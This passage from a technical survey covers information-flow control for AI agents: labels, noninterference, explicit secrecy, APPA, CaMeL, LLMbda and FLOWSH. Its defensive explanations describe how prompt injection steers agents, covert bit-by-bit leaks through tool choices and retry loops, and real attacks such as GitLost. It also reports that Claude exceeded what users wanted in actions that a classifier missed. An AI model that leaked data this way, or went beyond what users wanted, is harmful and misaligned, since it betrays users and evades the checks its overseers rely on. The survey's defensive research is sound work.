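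For example, an agent reads a customer ticket that only staff may see, then tries to email someone outside the company. A ruling can allow that email, but the context label still excludes outsiders, so a second email or a post on a public GitHub page needs a new ruling.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a ruling gives no lasting permission. It doesn't change the context label, and further reading cannot loosen that label, so a later call with the same requirement fails as well. They also prove that a manipulated model cannot forge a ruling, alter the approved call or widen a mandate. The model can still request anything a mandate covers, so a careless mandate weakens the protection.

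Ruling on each request alone does not stop the card-number trick, because each request may look harmless. APPA can add conditions based on the log of past actions. In one test task, the user asks the agent to send a release code to the customer team and then a copy to an archive. The policy allows only one such release, so it blocks the copy even though the user asked for both.

APPA can also change the data instead of permitting the call. In another test, the agent has to look up a new employee's "buddy" in a confidential personnel file and email the name. A registered redaction program removes the other personal details, and the cleaned text gets a less restrictive label. Nobody needs to approve sending the file itself, but the company has to trust the redaction program.

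| Method | What the approver accepts | What the agent may do afterwards | Ten to-do items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | One proposed action | Nothing more, unless the user chose "don't ask again" | Ten decisions |
| Endorsement in Prudentia | A piece of text as a source of instructions | Anything a trusted context allows, until it reads other untrusted data | One decision |
| Ruling in APPA | One exact call, within a mandate | Nothing more | Ten rulings, which software may issue |

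### Do people read the prompts?

Any safeguard that relies on human approval depends on the person paying attention. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

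A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because the projects weren't their own, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts. Even allowing for both, human approval looks like a weak safeguard for routine commands.

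Flow control could help by reducing the number of approval requests, since only calls that break a rule need approval. Kolluri and colleagues measured fewer approvals in most of their tests.

It can also ask the user a more useful question. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that compares published papers with a company's confidential design. One paper contains a planted instruction to install a package called `acme-compare` and run it on the design document. With ordinary prompts, the user sees a series of technical commands and keeps approving them. FLOWSH lets the safe commands run and stops at the package, warning that it may overwrite protected files and leak confidential information. Microsoft's prompt for chat channels is even more specific because it lists the people who would gain access.

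FLOWSH also postpones some decisions until a command's effects are known. It holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer, then lets the user accept or reject them together. This doesn't work for network requests, because nobody can recall data from a remote server. So FLOWSH blocks a suspect request before it leaves, and the agent can ask the user to allow that destination for its next attempt.

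People may still approve a rare, informative prompt without thinking. The experiment partly supports this objection, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. Asking less often would therefore probably solve only a small part of the problem. Better wording might help more. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they would notice a leak.

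False alarms could also teach users to ignore flow warnings. In Alex's inbox, the policy engine would prompt for approval of both a harmless thank-you note to Priya and a message that leaked her figures to Marco. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their measurements that users would approve legitimate calls and stop attacks, and they left the design of the prompts to future work. They warn that an attacker may try to manipulate what a prompt shows, and they suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, since attackers cannot change the labels.

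### Who else can approve

The person using the agent may not be the right person to ask for an exception. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a scheme in which each label names the data's owner, and only the owner may declassify it. Priya, rather than Alex, would then decide whether Marco sees the sales figures. She knows why the figures are secret, but the task has to wait until she answers. An attacker may also try to influence her decision. Myers and colleagues point out that restricting who may release data does not prevent this, so they also require robustness.

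An administrator can decide in advance for a whole organisation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, Team customers initially needed an administrator's approval to use auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with an automatic check. Organisations can add "hard deny" rules, which auto mode enforces even when a user requests the action. Deciding in advance spares administrators frequent prompts, but they can't foresee every legitimate exception, such as the auditor's summary.

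A fixed rule gives the same result no matter how many requests it handles. It works well when software can check the condition, such as whether a payment has arrived, but badly when the decision depends on what someone meant. An attacker who learns the condition may also find a way to meet it.

Another model can judge less predictable cases. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions that simpler rules have not already allowed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so the agent's arguments and text planted in a web page cannot reach it directly. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers were given, and its performance did not decline over a session.

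The classifier did less well in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

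Hiding the tool results also prevents the classifier from checking where the agent's data came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job number in a database or made it up. Labels could supply some of that information without showing the classifier any text an attacker wrote.

APPA can use a model as an authority while limiting the damage from its mistakes. A company could let a model approve sending meeting times to existing clients, but give it no mandate over medical records. If an attacker tricked the model into approving the release of a patient's file, the policy engine would still block the call.

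## What exactly is guaranteed, and what can still go wrong?

Even a policy engine that grants no exceptions may leak part of a secret, because flow-control systems offer guarantees of different strengths. Noninterference guarantees that nothing outsiders see depends on the secret. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which means that the agent never copies the secret to outsiders, but its behaviour may still reveal something about the secret.

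### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let view(w, u) be what the machine shows user u after running it. Let w − G be the same sequence with every command from the group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group K if

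view(w, u) = view(w − G, u) for every sequence w and every user u in K

People in K see exactly what they would have seen if nobody in G had used the machine. Goguen and Meseguer apply the same idea to a set of commands, such as those that create, change or delete a particular file. If these commands do not interfere with a user and the file did not exist at the start, the machine must always report to that user that the file does not exist, even after someone else has created it.

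For agents, it is easier to compare data than commands. Write d₁ =_L d₂ when two sets of stored data agree on everything labelled public and may differ in their secrets. Noninterference then requires that

d₁ =_L d₂ implies view(d₁) = view(d₂)

where view(d) is everything an outsider sees when the agent runs on d. In Alex's inbox, Priya's preview might report that sales rose 4% or that they fell 10%. Marco must receive the same messages from the agent either way, and if he gets no reply in one case, he must get none in the other.

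The integrity version requires that if two sets of data differ only in what strangers wrote, the trusted outputs must be the same. If this held for payments, an attacker could not cause, stop or redirect a payment by rewriting an email.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference for FIDES as too restrictive. In practice it would forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent had made a call that might read a secret. An agent that had opened its user's private calendar could not then look up a train time on the public web. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy instead, as had earlier systems that tracked private data in phone apps and web browsers.

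The definition separates what an agent did from why it did it. Suppose an agent runs on the data d₁, and let g be a record of everything its tool calls did to the stored data, such as "copy this cell into that file". Now replay the same steps on other data d₂. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such record g,

d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Suppose the agent copies Priya's sales figure into a public file. When we replay that step on the two versions of her email, the agent writes "up 4%" in one case and "down 10%" in the other. The public results differ, so the agent has broken the rule.

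Suppose the company has a prewritten public notice thanking staff for a good quarter, and the agent posts it only if sales rose. Anyone who knows the agent does this can infer from the notice that sales rose. The agent still satisfies explicit secrecy, because replaying the posting step produces the same notice whatever the sales figures are. The definition covers only the steps the agent took, so it doesn't take into account that the agent wouldn't have posted the notice if sales had fallen.

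In the basic agent loop, a label check would usually prevent this, because every argument carries the context label. The check can miss this when FIDES passes stored data by name, because the notice keeps its own public label and the permitted-flow policy checks that label rather than the label on the decision to post.

Costa and colleagues accept that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may infer "limited information" from the agent's decisions. The amount depends on the number of decisions. An attacker who had planted instructions might have the agent post one harmless notice for a 0 and another for a 1, revealing a secret bit by bit over many calls. Garby and colleagues similarly object that leaks through decisions can be efficient where a program can turn data into decisions and back. A policy could also check the label on the decision, as the position label in SPA allows,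 but it would then block an innocent notice posted after the agent had read anything secret.

### A leak through the step that never ran

Information that passes through a program's decisions is called an implicit flow. It can escape even a monitor that does track decisions, as in the variable `rich` that CaMeL left public. Fenton and Denning described the underlying problem in the 1970s. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, give a compact version, in which `secret` is either 0 or 1:

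```
public := 1; temp := 0
if secret = 1 then temp := 1
if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0
```

A simple monitor runs alongside the program and labels a variable secret whenever a line assigns a value to it inside a branch that depends on a secret.

| Line | When `secret` is 1 | When `secret` is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both variables are public | Both variables are public |
| 2 | `temp` becomes 1 and is now labelled secret | Nothing happens, so `temp` stays 0 and public |
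| 3 | Nothing happens, so `public` stays 1 | `public` becomes 0, which looks safe because `temp` is public |
| Result | `public` is 1, labelled public | `public` is 0, labelled public |

In both runs, `public` ends up equal to the secret and keeps its public label. Skipping an assignment reveals the secret, but the monitor cannot label an assignment that never happened.

The problem arises because a variable's label can change during a run. That flexibility is useful. As the tutorial *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) explains, a program can make a secret variable public again by overwriting it with public data. The usual repair is to restrict changes in the other direction. Before the program assigns to a variable x, the monitor takes the position label pc, as in SPA, checks that

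pc ⊑ label(x)

and stops the program if the check fails. Here the monitor stops at line 2 when the secret is 1, because a secret decision is about to change a public variable.

This check, called no-sensitive-upgrade, also stops safe programs. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* that it halts a program even if nothing ever reads the changed variable. They extend a milder method, which allows the assignment but marks the variable "partially leaked", then stops the program only if it later tries to make a decision based on that variable.

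Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a monitor that tracks only the lines that run. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no such monitor can catch every leak without interfering with some programs that a standard analysis, done before the program starts, would certify as safe. The advance analysis also covers the branch that doesn't run. A design like CaMeL could use this analysis because its planner writes the whole program before anything runs. The analysis is harder to apply to an agent that keeps writing new code as it works.

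A conversation with a model can leak a secret in the same way a variable can. Garby and colleagues demonstrate this in LLMbda, their programming language for agents. A program asks a model to remember that x is false. If a secret value is true, the program sends a second message telling the model to set x to true. The program then asks the model for x. When the secret is false, the program never sends the second message, so the conversation contains nothing labelled secret and the answer would be labelled public, even though it reveals the secret. LLMbda applies the no-sensitive-upgrade check to the conversation and stops the program when it tries to send the second message. A programmer can keep the program from being stopped by labelling the conversation secret from the beginning, which makes the answer secret in both cases.

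### Where tracked code meets untracked code

An outsider can see when a program is stopped, and this can reveal a secret. In the example above, the outsider learns that the secret was 0 if a result appears and 1 if the program stops. Most proofs in this field allow for such leaks, and the guarantee they establish is called "termination-insensitive". A program that shows its results only at the end leaks a single bit this way, but Bichhawat and colleagues note that a program with visible outputs along the way can leak more.

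A loop around the program can turn that small leak into a large one. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter, which tracks labels, runs inside an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track them. When the interpreter stops a program, the loop starts another attempt without carrying over any labels, even though the new attempt depends on how the last one ended.

Suppose a customer's balance is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. One program stops if the balance is at least 512. Depending on whether it stopped, the next uses a threshold of 768 or 256, and so on. Each attempt halves the remaining possibilities, so ten attempts reveal the exact balance, although no single program leaks more than one bit. CaMeL censors what the loop passes on to limit the damage, but without a proof that this is enough.

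Garby and colleagues conclude that a flow guarantee holds only as far as the tracking reaches, and that tracking "rarely reaches everywhere". The guarantee may therefore not hold for untracked code that reacts to an agent, such as an error log or a script that restarts failed jobs.

In an agent called Randori, the retry loop is written in LLMbda, so labels carry over from one attempt to the next. On its own, this would make the agent useless after one bad attempt with untrusted data. Randori therefore tests its program with simulated tools and an artificial bank account, and repairs it until it works, before running it on real data. This removes the loop from the agent, but a person or script outside the agent could recreate it by running the agent again after each failure.

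### A theorem about every program in a language

Costa and colleagues proved explicit secrecy for one agent loop, whatever tools it uses. CaMeL's planner can write many different programs, but the CaMeL paper proves no comparable theorem and calls a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues proved termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference for every program that LLMbda can express, including agents that generate code and run it.

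Noninterference compares two starting points that look alike to an observer with a given label. The theorem is "probabilistic" because a language model samples its replies, so the same agent can behave differently on the same data. Costa and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. LLMbda's theorem instead compares the probabilities of everything the observer might see. "Termination-insensitive" means that the secret may affect whether the program produces a result at all, including whether a label check stops it.

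Combining the last two ideas takes some care. For example, a program might toss a coin and print the outcome, but hang instead if the coin lands tails and a secret bit is 1.

| Secret bit | Prints "heads" | Prints "tails" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

This program leaks only by hanging, so a termination-insensitive definition should accept it. Garby and colleagues first tried requiring that the runs that finish have the same output probabilities whether the secret bit is 0 or 1. That definition would reject the program, because half of the finished runs print "heads" if the bit is 0 and all of them do if it is 1.

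The definition they settled on works differently. Let μ₁(q) and μ₂(q) be the probabilities of a visible outcome q from the two starting points. There must be a set of numbers ω(q), adding up to at most 1, such that

μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₂(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q

We can test this by adding up the larger probability for each outcome. The coin program passes with ½ + ½ = 1, while a program that always prints the secret bit fails with 1 + 1 = 2.

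The definition also limits how much hanging can reveal. Half the sum of the differences between μ₁ and μ₂ cannot exceed the average probability of getting no result. Both numbers are ¼ for the coin program. If a program always finishes, the average is zero, so μ₁ and μ₂ must be identical.

The proof constructs ω from an altered version of the program, which skips any part of the computation where the label rises above what the observer may see and substitutes a blank value. The altered program never uses the secret, so it gives the same probabilities from both starting points. It also never gets stuck in a secret part, so each visible outcome is at least as likely as in the original. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

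Code written by a model needs no special treatment. It runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, and everything it computes inherits that label. The theorem holds for any code, even if an attacker controls every word of the model's reply.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The interpreter that runs LLMbda agents is also written in Lean, and the theorems are about that interpreter. A correct proof about the design alone would not have caught a mistake in the code that implements it, such as CaMeL's handling of the branch not taken.

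### What remains after an endorsement

Endorsement deliberately breaks noninterference for integrity by letting untrusted data influence trusted outputs. For programs that use endorsement, Garby and colleagues' "insulated" theorem splits each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. It shows that noninterference still holds for an observer who may see data of any integrity but only some secrets. Secrets therefore cannot reach public outputs, even if an attacker chooses every untrusted input and the program endorses arbitrary data. If the two parts were swapped, the same theorem would allow declassification while protecting integrity.

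The theorem does not protect against an agent acting on the endorsed data itself. Only two attacks succeeded in the researchers' tests of Randori. In both, the agent had endorsed instructions from a file whose contents the attacker had replaced with a payment request.

LLMbda prevents the simplest abuse of endorsement, because an endorsed value can be no more trusted than the decisions that led to its endorsement. If a hostile page causes a model to write code that endorses the attacker's data, that code runs in an untrusted context and its endorsements have no effect.

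An attacker can get around this if the program endorses the page's text before giving it to the model. The model's code then runs as trusted, and its endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse any value already marked. They show that LLMbda's existing theorems still hold with this change, but they have not proved exactly what protection it adds.

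Some assumptions lie outside all of these proofs:

- The developer has labelled data sources correctly and has put a check in front of every tool that can do damage.
- The program contains its own data and tools. Randori's bank account is a simulation written in LLMbda, and a real bank's software would sit outside the theorem.
- The model's reply depends only on the current conversation and chance. A hosted model that remembered things from other conversations would break this assumption.
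- The code that sends a request to the model over the network works properly. Lean treats it as a sealed component and does not verify it.

### How much can a short answer carry?

FIDES and APPA both let a planner see a short answer drawn from restricted data, on the grounds that it has little room for an attack or a secret. Information theory makes "little room" exact. An answer with k possible values carries at most

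log₂ k bits

A yes/no answer carries 1 bit, a choice among four severity levels carries 2, and a choice among 64 options carries 6.

If the planner asks n questions with k possible answers each, there are kⁿ possible sets of answers. They carry at most

log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits

so n questions can carry n times as much as one. A sixteen-digit card number has 10¹⁶ possible values, or about 53.2 bits, so 54 yes/no questions are enough to extract it. A limit on the size of each answer therefore does little without a limit on the number of questions, and the count has to continue across sessions.

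The bits in each field of a structured answer add up in the same way. In Kravchenko and colleagues' issue-tracker example, 10,000 possible tickets, four severity levels and eight components would make 320,000 possible answers, so one answer can carry about 18.3 bits. A refusal or an error also counts as an answer, so the reply to a yes/no question that can fail has three possible values and can carry about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3).

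The same calculation applies to the decisions that explicit secrecy leaves unprotected. If an agent chooses among eight tools for each call and an outsider can see every choice, ten calls could leak 30 bits, which is enough to identify one person among a billion.

These figures are upper limits. If almost no emails contain a meeting request, a "no" reveals very little. The calculation measures how much information passes, not how much it matters. One bit can reveal whether a patient has a disease, or cause an agent to cancel an order.

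The limit holds only if software enforces the list. Garby and colleagues describe a function that endorses a value only if it appears on a fixed list. The function first makes an endorsed copy of the value and looks for that copy on the list. If it finds a match, it returns the endorsed copy; otherwise, it returns the original, still untrusted. Checking the original first would not work, because the decision to endorse would then depend on untrusted data and the endorsement would have no effect. The list must also stay fixed, since an attacker who could add to it could get any text endorsed.

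The method suits yes/no answers and categories but not account numbers, because a company cannot list in advance every supplier it may want to pay. In Randori's banking tasks, most of the useful endorsements were of open-ended values like these, and the only justification for trusting them was that the user had asked the agent to follow the file. Garby and colleagues also have not yet formally proved that the function keeps to the log₂ k limit.

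### Failures that the theorems leave open

All the definitions above take the labels as given. They compare only sets of data that agree on everything labelled public. If a tool mistakenly labels a confidential ledger public, the definitions don't compare sets of data in which the ledger differs, so an agent can publish the ledger without breaking noninterference.

The records a policy engine relies on can also be wrong. APPA can enforce a rule that an agent must not make the same payment twice, but it depends on the payment tool to report whether the payment went through. If the bank makes the payment but the confirmation gets lost, APPA's log shows no completed payment, and the agent may pay again. Kravchenko and colleagues suggest checking the log against the bank's records, or giving each payment a unique number so that the bank ignores duplicates.

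A correct system can enforce the wrong policy. Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four stages: find out what security a community needs, write it down formally, describe the system, and prove that the system meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. If a company forgets to remove a former contractor from a document's reader set, a policy engine that works perfectly will still let the agent send them the document.

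Permitted data can also reveal more than its owner intended. Suppose a manager is allowed to see a team's average salary each month. If one person joins in June and nobody else's pay changes, the manager can work out the newcomer's salary from the May and June averages. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left such inferences out of their model.

False content can do harm without changing anything the agent does. Suppose a supplier's email falsely claims that a delayed shipment is on schedule. The planner has a quarantined model summarise the email, then sends the summary to the user without reading it. The planner makes the same tool calls as it would for an honest email, and the summary is correctly labelled untrusted. The user may still believe the summary and promise a customer delivery by Friday, because rules about the agent's actions don't cover what the user does.

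The theorems do not restrict the trusted user either, so an agent that writes a threatening letter on request can still satisfy noninterference.

Costa et al. and Kravchenko et al. exclude timing from their models, and Costa et al. also exclude the size of network messages. Suppose a law firm's agent searches a confidential archive only for clients involved in a lawsuit, then sends every client the same reply. The search delays the reply, so someone who knows about the search can tell from the delay that a lawsuit exists. The firm could send every reply a fixed time after the request, but clients without lawsuits would then wait longer.

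Finally, a planner that uses only trusted data can still make mistakes within its permissions, such as deleting the wrong draft or booking a trip for the wrong week. In LLMbda, a plan without endorsements cannot do anything the tools' checks forbid, even if an attacker fully controls the model. But if the planner can write its own endorsements, as in Randori, a careless planner can endorse far more than the task needs.

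## What has to be built around the model?

The guarantees of FIDES and LLMbda depend on every tool labelling its data correctly and on a check before every call to a tool that can do damage. A language model provides neither, so developers and administrators have to write the labelling code, prevent the checks from being bypassed, store labels between sessions and write a policy for each tool.

### Sources have to supply the labels

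A policy engine can't tell from a text who may read it. The service that stores the text usually can, so the tool that fetches the text is the natural place to attach a label. GitHub and Microsoft added labels to GitHub's MCP server, the program through which agents read and change data on GitHub. The documentation of the labelling code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), gives these rules for version 1.0.5:

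| Data | From a public repository | From a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Untrusted, public | Trusted, private |
| Issues | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |
| Issue search across several repositories | Untrusted, public if every match is public | Untrusted, private if any match is private |

The server treats public files as untrusted because anyone may have written part of them through a pull request, and it always treats issues as untrusted. It treats files in a private repository as trusted because only collaborators can add them.

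Other parts of the same project have different rules for which content to trust. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on a repository automatically, treats everything in a private repository as approved, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. Microsoft also describes issues from private repositories as trusted. Suppose an employee pastes a customer's complaint containing a planted instruction into an issue in a private repository. Of these three rules, only the one in the MCP server's code marks the complaint as untrusted.

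The first version of the search rule had the join backwards. In *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*, GitHub developer gokhanarkan (2026) proposed labelling a result public if any matching repository was public. A search that found one public and one private issue would have returned the private text with a public label. The developer's tests contained the same mistake, so they passed, and an automatic review by GitHub's Copilot raised three other problems but missed this one. A human reviewer then objected that a reader of the combined result must be entitled to read every private repository in it, and the developer reversed the rule before GitHub adopted the code. Under the original rule, even a policy engine that worked correctly would have let agents publish private issues.

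In that version, the server attached no label if it failed to look up a repository's visibility or collaborators. The agent's software then has to decide what a missing label means. Computing labels also took extra requests, 60 of them for a search that matched 30 private repositories. Version 1.0.5 sends only the word "private" and leaves the agent's software to look up the readers when the agent tries to send something.

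The labels also have to reach that software. MCP messages have a metadata field, and Microsoft puts labels there for both tool calls and results. A label can cover a whole message or one part of it. In Microsoft's example, a call to post a chat message is labeled untrusted and public as a whole, but the chat text is labeled trusted and readable by only two people. Software that doesn't understand the labels ignores them and works as before, without the protection.

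Most servers supply no labels. Microsoft released a gateway for these servers, a program that sits between the agent and the server and adds the labels. Someone must still describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that computes their labels, and choose or write a policy for the tool.

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses integrity labels to keep text away from the model altogether. GitHub Next ranks content in five levels:

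- **merged:** code that has entered the main branch;
- **approved:** content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators;
- **unapproved:** content from other contributors, including first-time ones;
- **none:** content from anonymous users and users with no history;
- **blocked:** content from accounts that the maintainers have banned.

A maintainer sets a minimum level. GitHub explains that the gateway removes anything below it before the result reaches the model, and logs each removal. The agent's context therefore never falls below the minimum, whereas in the basic agent loop the context's label falls as soon as the agent reads one hostile comment. But an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers needs a low minimum to work.

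Maintainers can raise a single item to "approved" by adding a tag or, if they have enabled the option, a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up. The scheme depends on the security of maintainers' accounts, because if an attacker takes one over, GitHub labels the attacker's comments as approved.

### Every route out needs a check

A label protects data only if every route for sending it goes through the policy engine, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. Developers can easily miss a route. The gateway in GitHub Agentic Workflows originally checked MCP tool calls, but an agent could also run `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which contacted GitHub directly. A code change, *feat* (lpcox, 2026), closed this gap by placing a proxy between the program and GitHub. The preview gateway in Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, has a similar limit. It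 covers only new MCP tools created in the Foundry portal, and excludes those that use one of Microsoft's login methods.

A blunter solution is to remove the agent's write access. GitHub Agentic Workflows gives the agent read-only access and has it submit proposed changes to a separate component that has write permission. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, sets the requirements for that component. The workflow's author must list every permitted kind of change, such as adding a comment, and the system blocks the rest, according to GitHub's *Example*. The planning layer described in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) also limits the number of calls and removes secrets from the output.

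These restrictions limit which actions an agent takes but not which repository's data those actions may carry. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. A public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post a public comment. Listing the permitted actions did not help because posting a comment was one of them. GitHub Next says its system tracks secrecy but does not yet enforce it, so it cannot prevent leaks between repositories. A permitted-flow check on the comment would have addressed GitLost directly, and the same kind of check would have addressed Invariant Labs' attack on Claude Desktop a year earlier.

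### FLOWSH: judging a command by what it does

The shell, through which an agent runs commands on a computer, is the hardest tool to check. A policy engine can check an email's recipient before the email is sent, but it can't determine a shell command's effects from its text, because the command may start other programs. For instance, `curl URL | bash` downloads a program and runs it immediately, but the command doesn't show what that program will do.

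A simple policy engine could ask for approval before every command and treat all output as secret and untrusted. In FLOWSH, Kim and colleagues instead let the command run under observation:

1. FLOWSH starts the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only links to the outside are monitored files and a network proxy. The command's label starts at the agent's context label. If the agent has passed in any stored variables, FLOWSH joins their labels too.
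2. A monitor inside the operating system's kernel records each file that the command opens, including files opened by other programs it starts. FLOWSH joins each file's label into the command's label.
3. When the command contacts a server, the proxy identifies the server and checks whether data with the command's current label may go there. If not, the request never leaves the computer.
4. FLOWSH joins the label of each contacted server into the command's label before any reply arrives.
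5. File changes go into a temporary layer, so the real files stay as they were. When the command finishes, FLOWSH checks each changed file against the command's final label, then applies the changes or asks the user.
6. The command's printed output gets the final label, which passes to the agent's context if the model reads it.

If a command c opens the files F(c) and contacts the servers E(c), its final label is

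ℓ_sh(c) = ℓ_ctx ⊔ ℓ_arg ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e)

where ℓ_ctx is the agent's context label, ℓ_arg the label of any variables, and the last two terms join the labels of every file f in F(c) and every server e in E(c).

Suppose an agent with a trusted, public context runs a script that reads a design document and downloads a paper. The document is trusted, but only the user and the research team may read it. The paper is public and untrusted. The command's label becomes

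(T, L) ⊔ (T, {user, research}) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, {user, research})

The script is now allowed to save its comparison in the project folder. It is not allowed to send anything to an outside server, because the label is untrusted and the server is not a permitted reader. It is also not allowed to change files such as `.bashrc`, because the computer runs them automatically later and an attacker could use them to plant a program.

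Kim and colleagues count every web request as sending data, even one that only fetches a page, because the address can carry a secret. They cite OpenAI agents that had read-only access to the web but still posted on a public wiki and exchanged messages with other agents. The sandbox would also stop the `ping` attack on Claude Code, because it blocks direct requests to a directory server.

The monitor favours caution over precision. Opening a file counts as reading all of it. If a command reads a secret at the end, the label also rises on files it wrote at the beginning, because FLOWSH checks file changes only after the command finishes. If records arrive too quickly, FLOWSH pauses the command while it catches up. If it still loses a record, it applies the most restrictive label, because the command may have read anything.

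FLOWSH is less precise about data from the network. It gives each server a single label, so everything on GitHub counts as equally trustworthy, whether an employee or an attacker wrote it. In the tests, Kim and colleagues labelled package registries, which distribute software, as trusted. A hostile package that an agent installed from such a registry in a trusted context would therefore count as trusted. FLOWSH also stops every program a command has started once the command ends, so an agent can't leave a web server running between commands. These limits did not let any attack through in the tests, though agents completed fewer tasks because of the restrictions.

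### Labels have to outlast the conversation

A planted instruction can survive in stored text after a conversation ends, as in the attack on ChatGPT's memories. A context label disappears when the conversation ends, so the label has to be stored with the text.

FLOWSH stores labels in extended attributes, small fields that Linux keeps alongside a file. The label belongs to the file, not its name, so it still applies if a command opens the file through a different path. FLOWSH keeps separate labels for a file's contents and for the names in a folder, since a name like "layoffs-march" can reveal a secret without anyone opening the file. Commands cannot change the labels, because FLOWSH discards any labels they write and stores its own.

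Other systems may lose file labels between sessions. Kim and colleagues compare FLOWSH with Tether and ActPlane, which also monitor agents' commands. Tether keeps labels in the monitor's memory and ActPlane in the kernel, but neither system's paper explains how file labels persist.

Storing labels also lets restrictions build up on disk. When a command changes an existing file, FLOWSH joins the file's old label with the command's label. An agent that adds one line from a website to a trusted notes file makes the whole file untrusted for every future agent that reads it. Approving the change doesn't prevent this, because FLOWSH applies the same label to approved changes.

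Programs outside the sandbox can change a file's labels, and FLOWSH depends on them to do so correctly. The labels are stored in extended attributes, which belong to the local file system, so a label is likely to disappear when someone uploads the file to a service that doesn't store labels. Another agent that downloads the file has to rely on whatever label the service provides.

### Each tool needs a policy

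A policy engine needs to know what each tool can do with the data it receives. Microsoft's example for posting to a Teams chat channel uses Rego, a language for writing access rules. It applies the either-condition rule, and its lines do the following:

1. Set the default decision to "deny".
2. Define three possible answers, "allow", "deny" and "ask", each with a message for the user.
3. Look up the label of the whole tool call and note whether it is trusted.
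4. Look up who may read the text of the message.
5. Take the team and channel from the call, and ask the Teams server for the channel's current members.
6. Turn the members and the permitted readers into two sets of user IDs.
7. Subtract the permitted readers from the members. The people left over would gain access to the text.
8. Write a message that lists those people.
9. If the call is trusted, allow it. Otherwise, if nobody is left over, allow it. Otherwise, ask the user and show the message from step 8.
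10. If none of these conditions applies, deny the call.

The rule for asking the user requires only that the number of people left over be at least zero, which is true of any count. The final "deny" can therefore take effect only if the policy engine can't compute that number, for instance because the member list is missing.

Step 4 of the rule requires a list of readers. A text labelled "public" has no list, so unless the lookup converts the label into one, every member will count as unauthorised and the rule will require permission to post public information. That error is harmless, but it shows how easily a short policy can go wrong. The rule also checks only current members, so it misses people who join the channel later and scroll back to read the post.

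Step 5 makes its own tool call, which must not create a new leak. Microsoft therefore restricts policies to read-only tools that do not reach the open internet.

Simpler policy formats are easier to check but express less. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the two main settings for a tool are whether it may run in an untrusted context and the most confidential data it may receive. The documentation describes three confidentiality levels: "public", "private" and "user identity". In Alex's inbox, these levels can't distinguish Priya from Marco, because both are colleagues who may read some private emails but not others.

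FLOWSH's format falls in between. An administrator lists file paths and web addresses and gives each the most restrictive labels that may flow there. Two entries for all web addresses, (U, L) and (T, H), express the either-condition rule. If the administrator deletes the second entry, FLOWSH no longer releases confidential data just because the context is trusted, so it can also catch the agent's own mistakes. Kim and colleagues chose this format partly because complex rule sets are hard to configure correctly.

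### Tools that nobody has labelled

A company that connects an agent to hundreds of tools will not label them all on the first day. One option is to infer labels and policies from descriptions that tools already have. MCP lets a tool's developer state whether the tool only reads data, whether it deals with the open internet, and whether it can destroy anything. Microsoft suggests these rules:

- Always allow a tool that only reads data and stays off the open internet.
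- Allow a tool that reads from the open internet only if all its arguments are public.
- Ask the user before running a destructive tool.
- Label results from the open internet as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private.

MCP calls these descriptions "hints", and a policy based on them is reliable only if the developer described the tool accurately. If a developer wrongly describes a tool as staying off the open internet, the policy could let the tool receive a secret and send it to a stranger.

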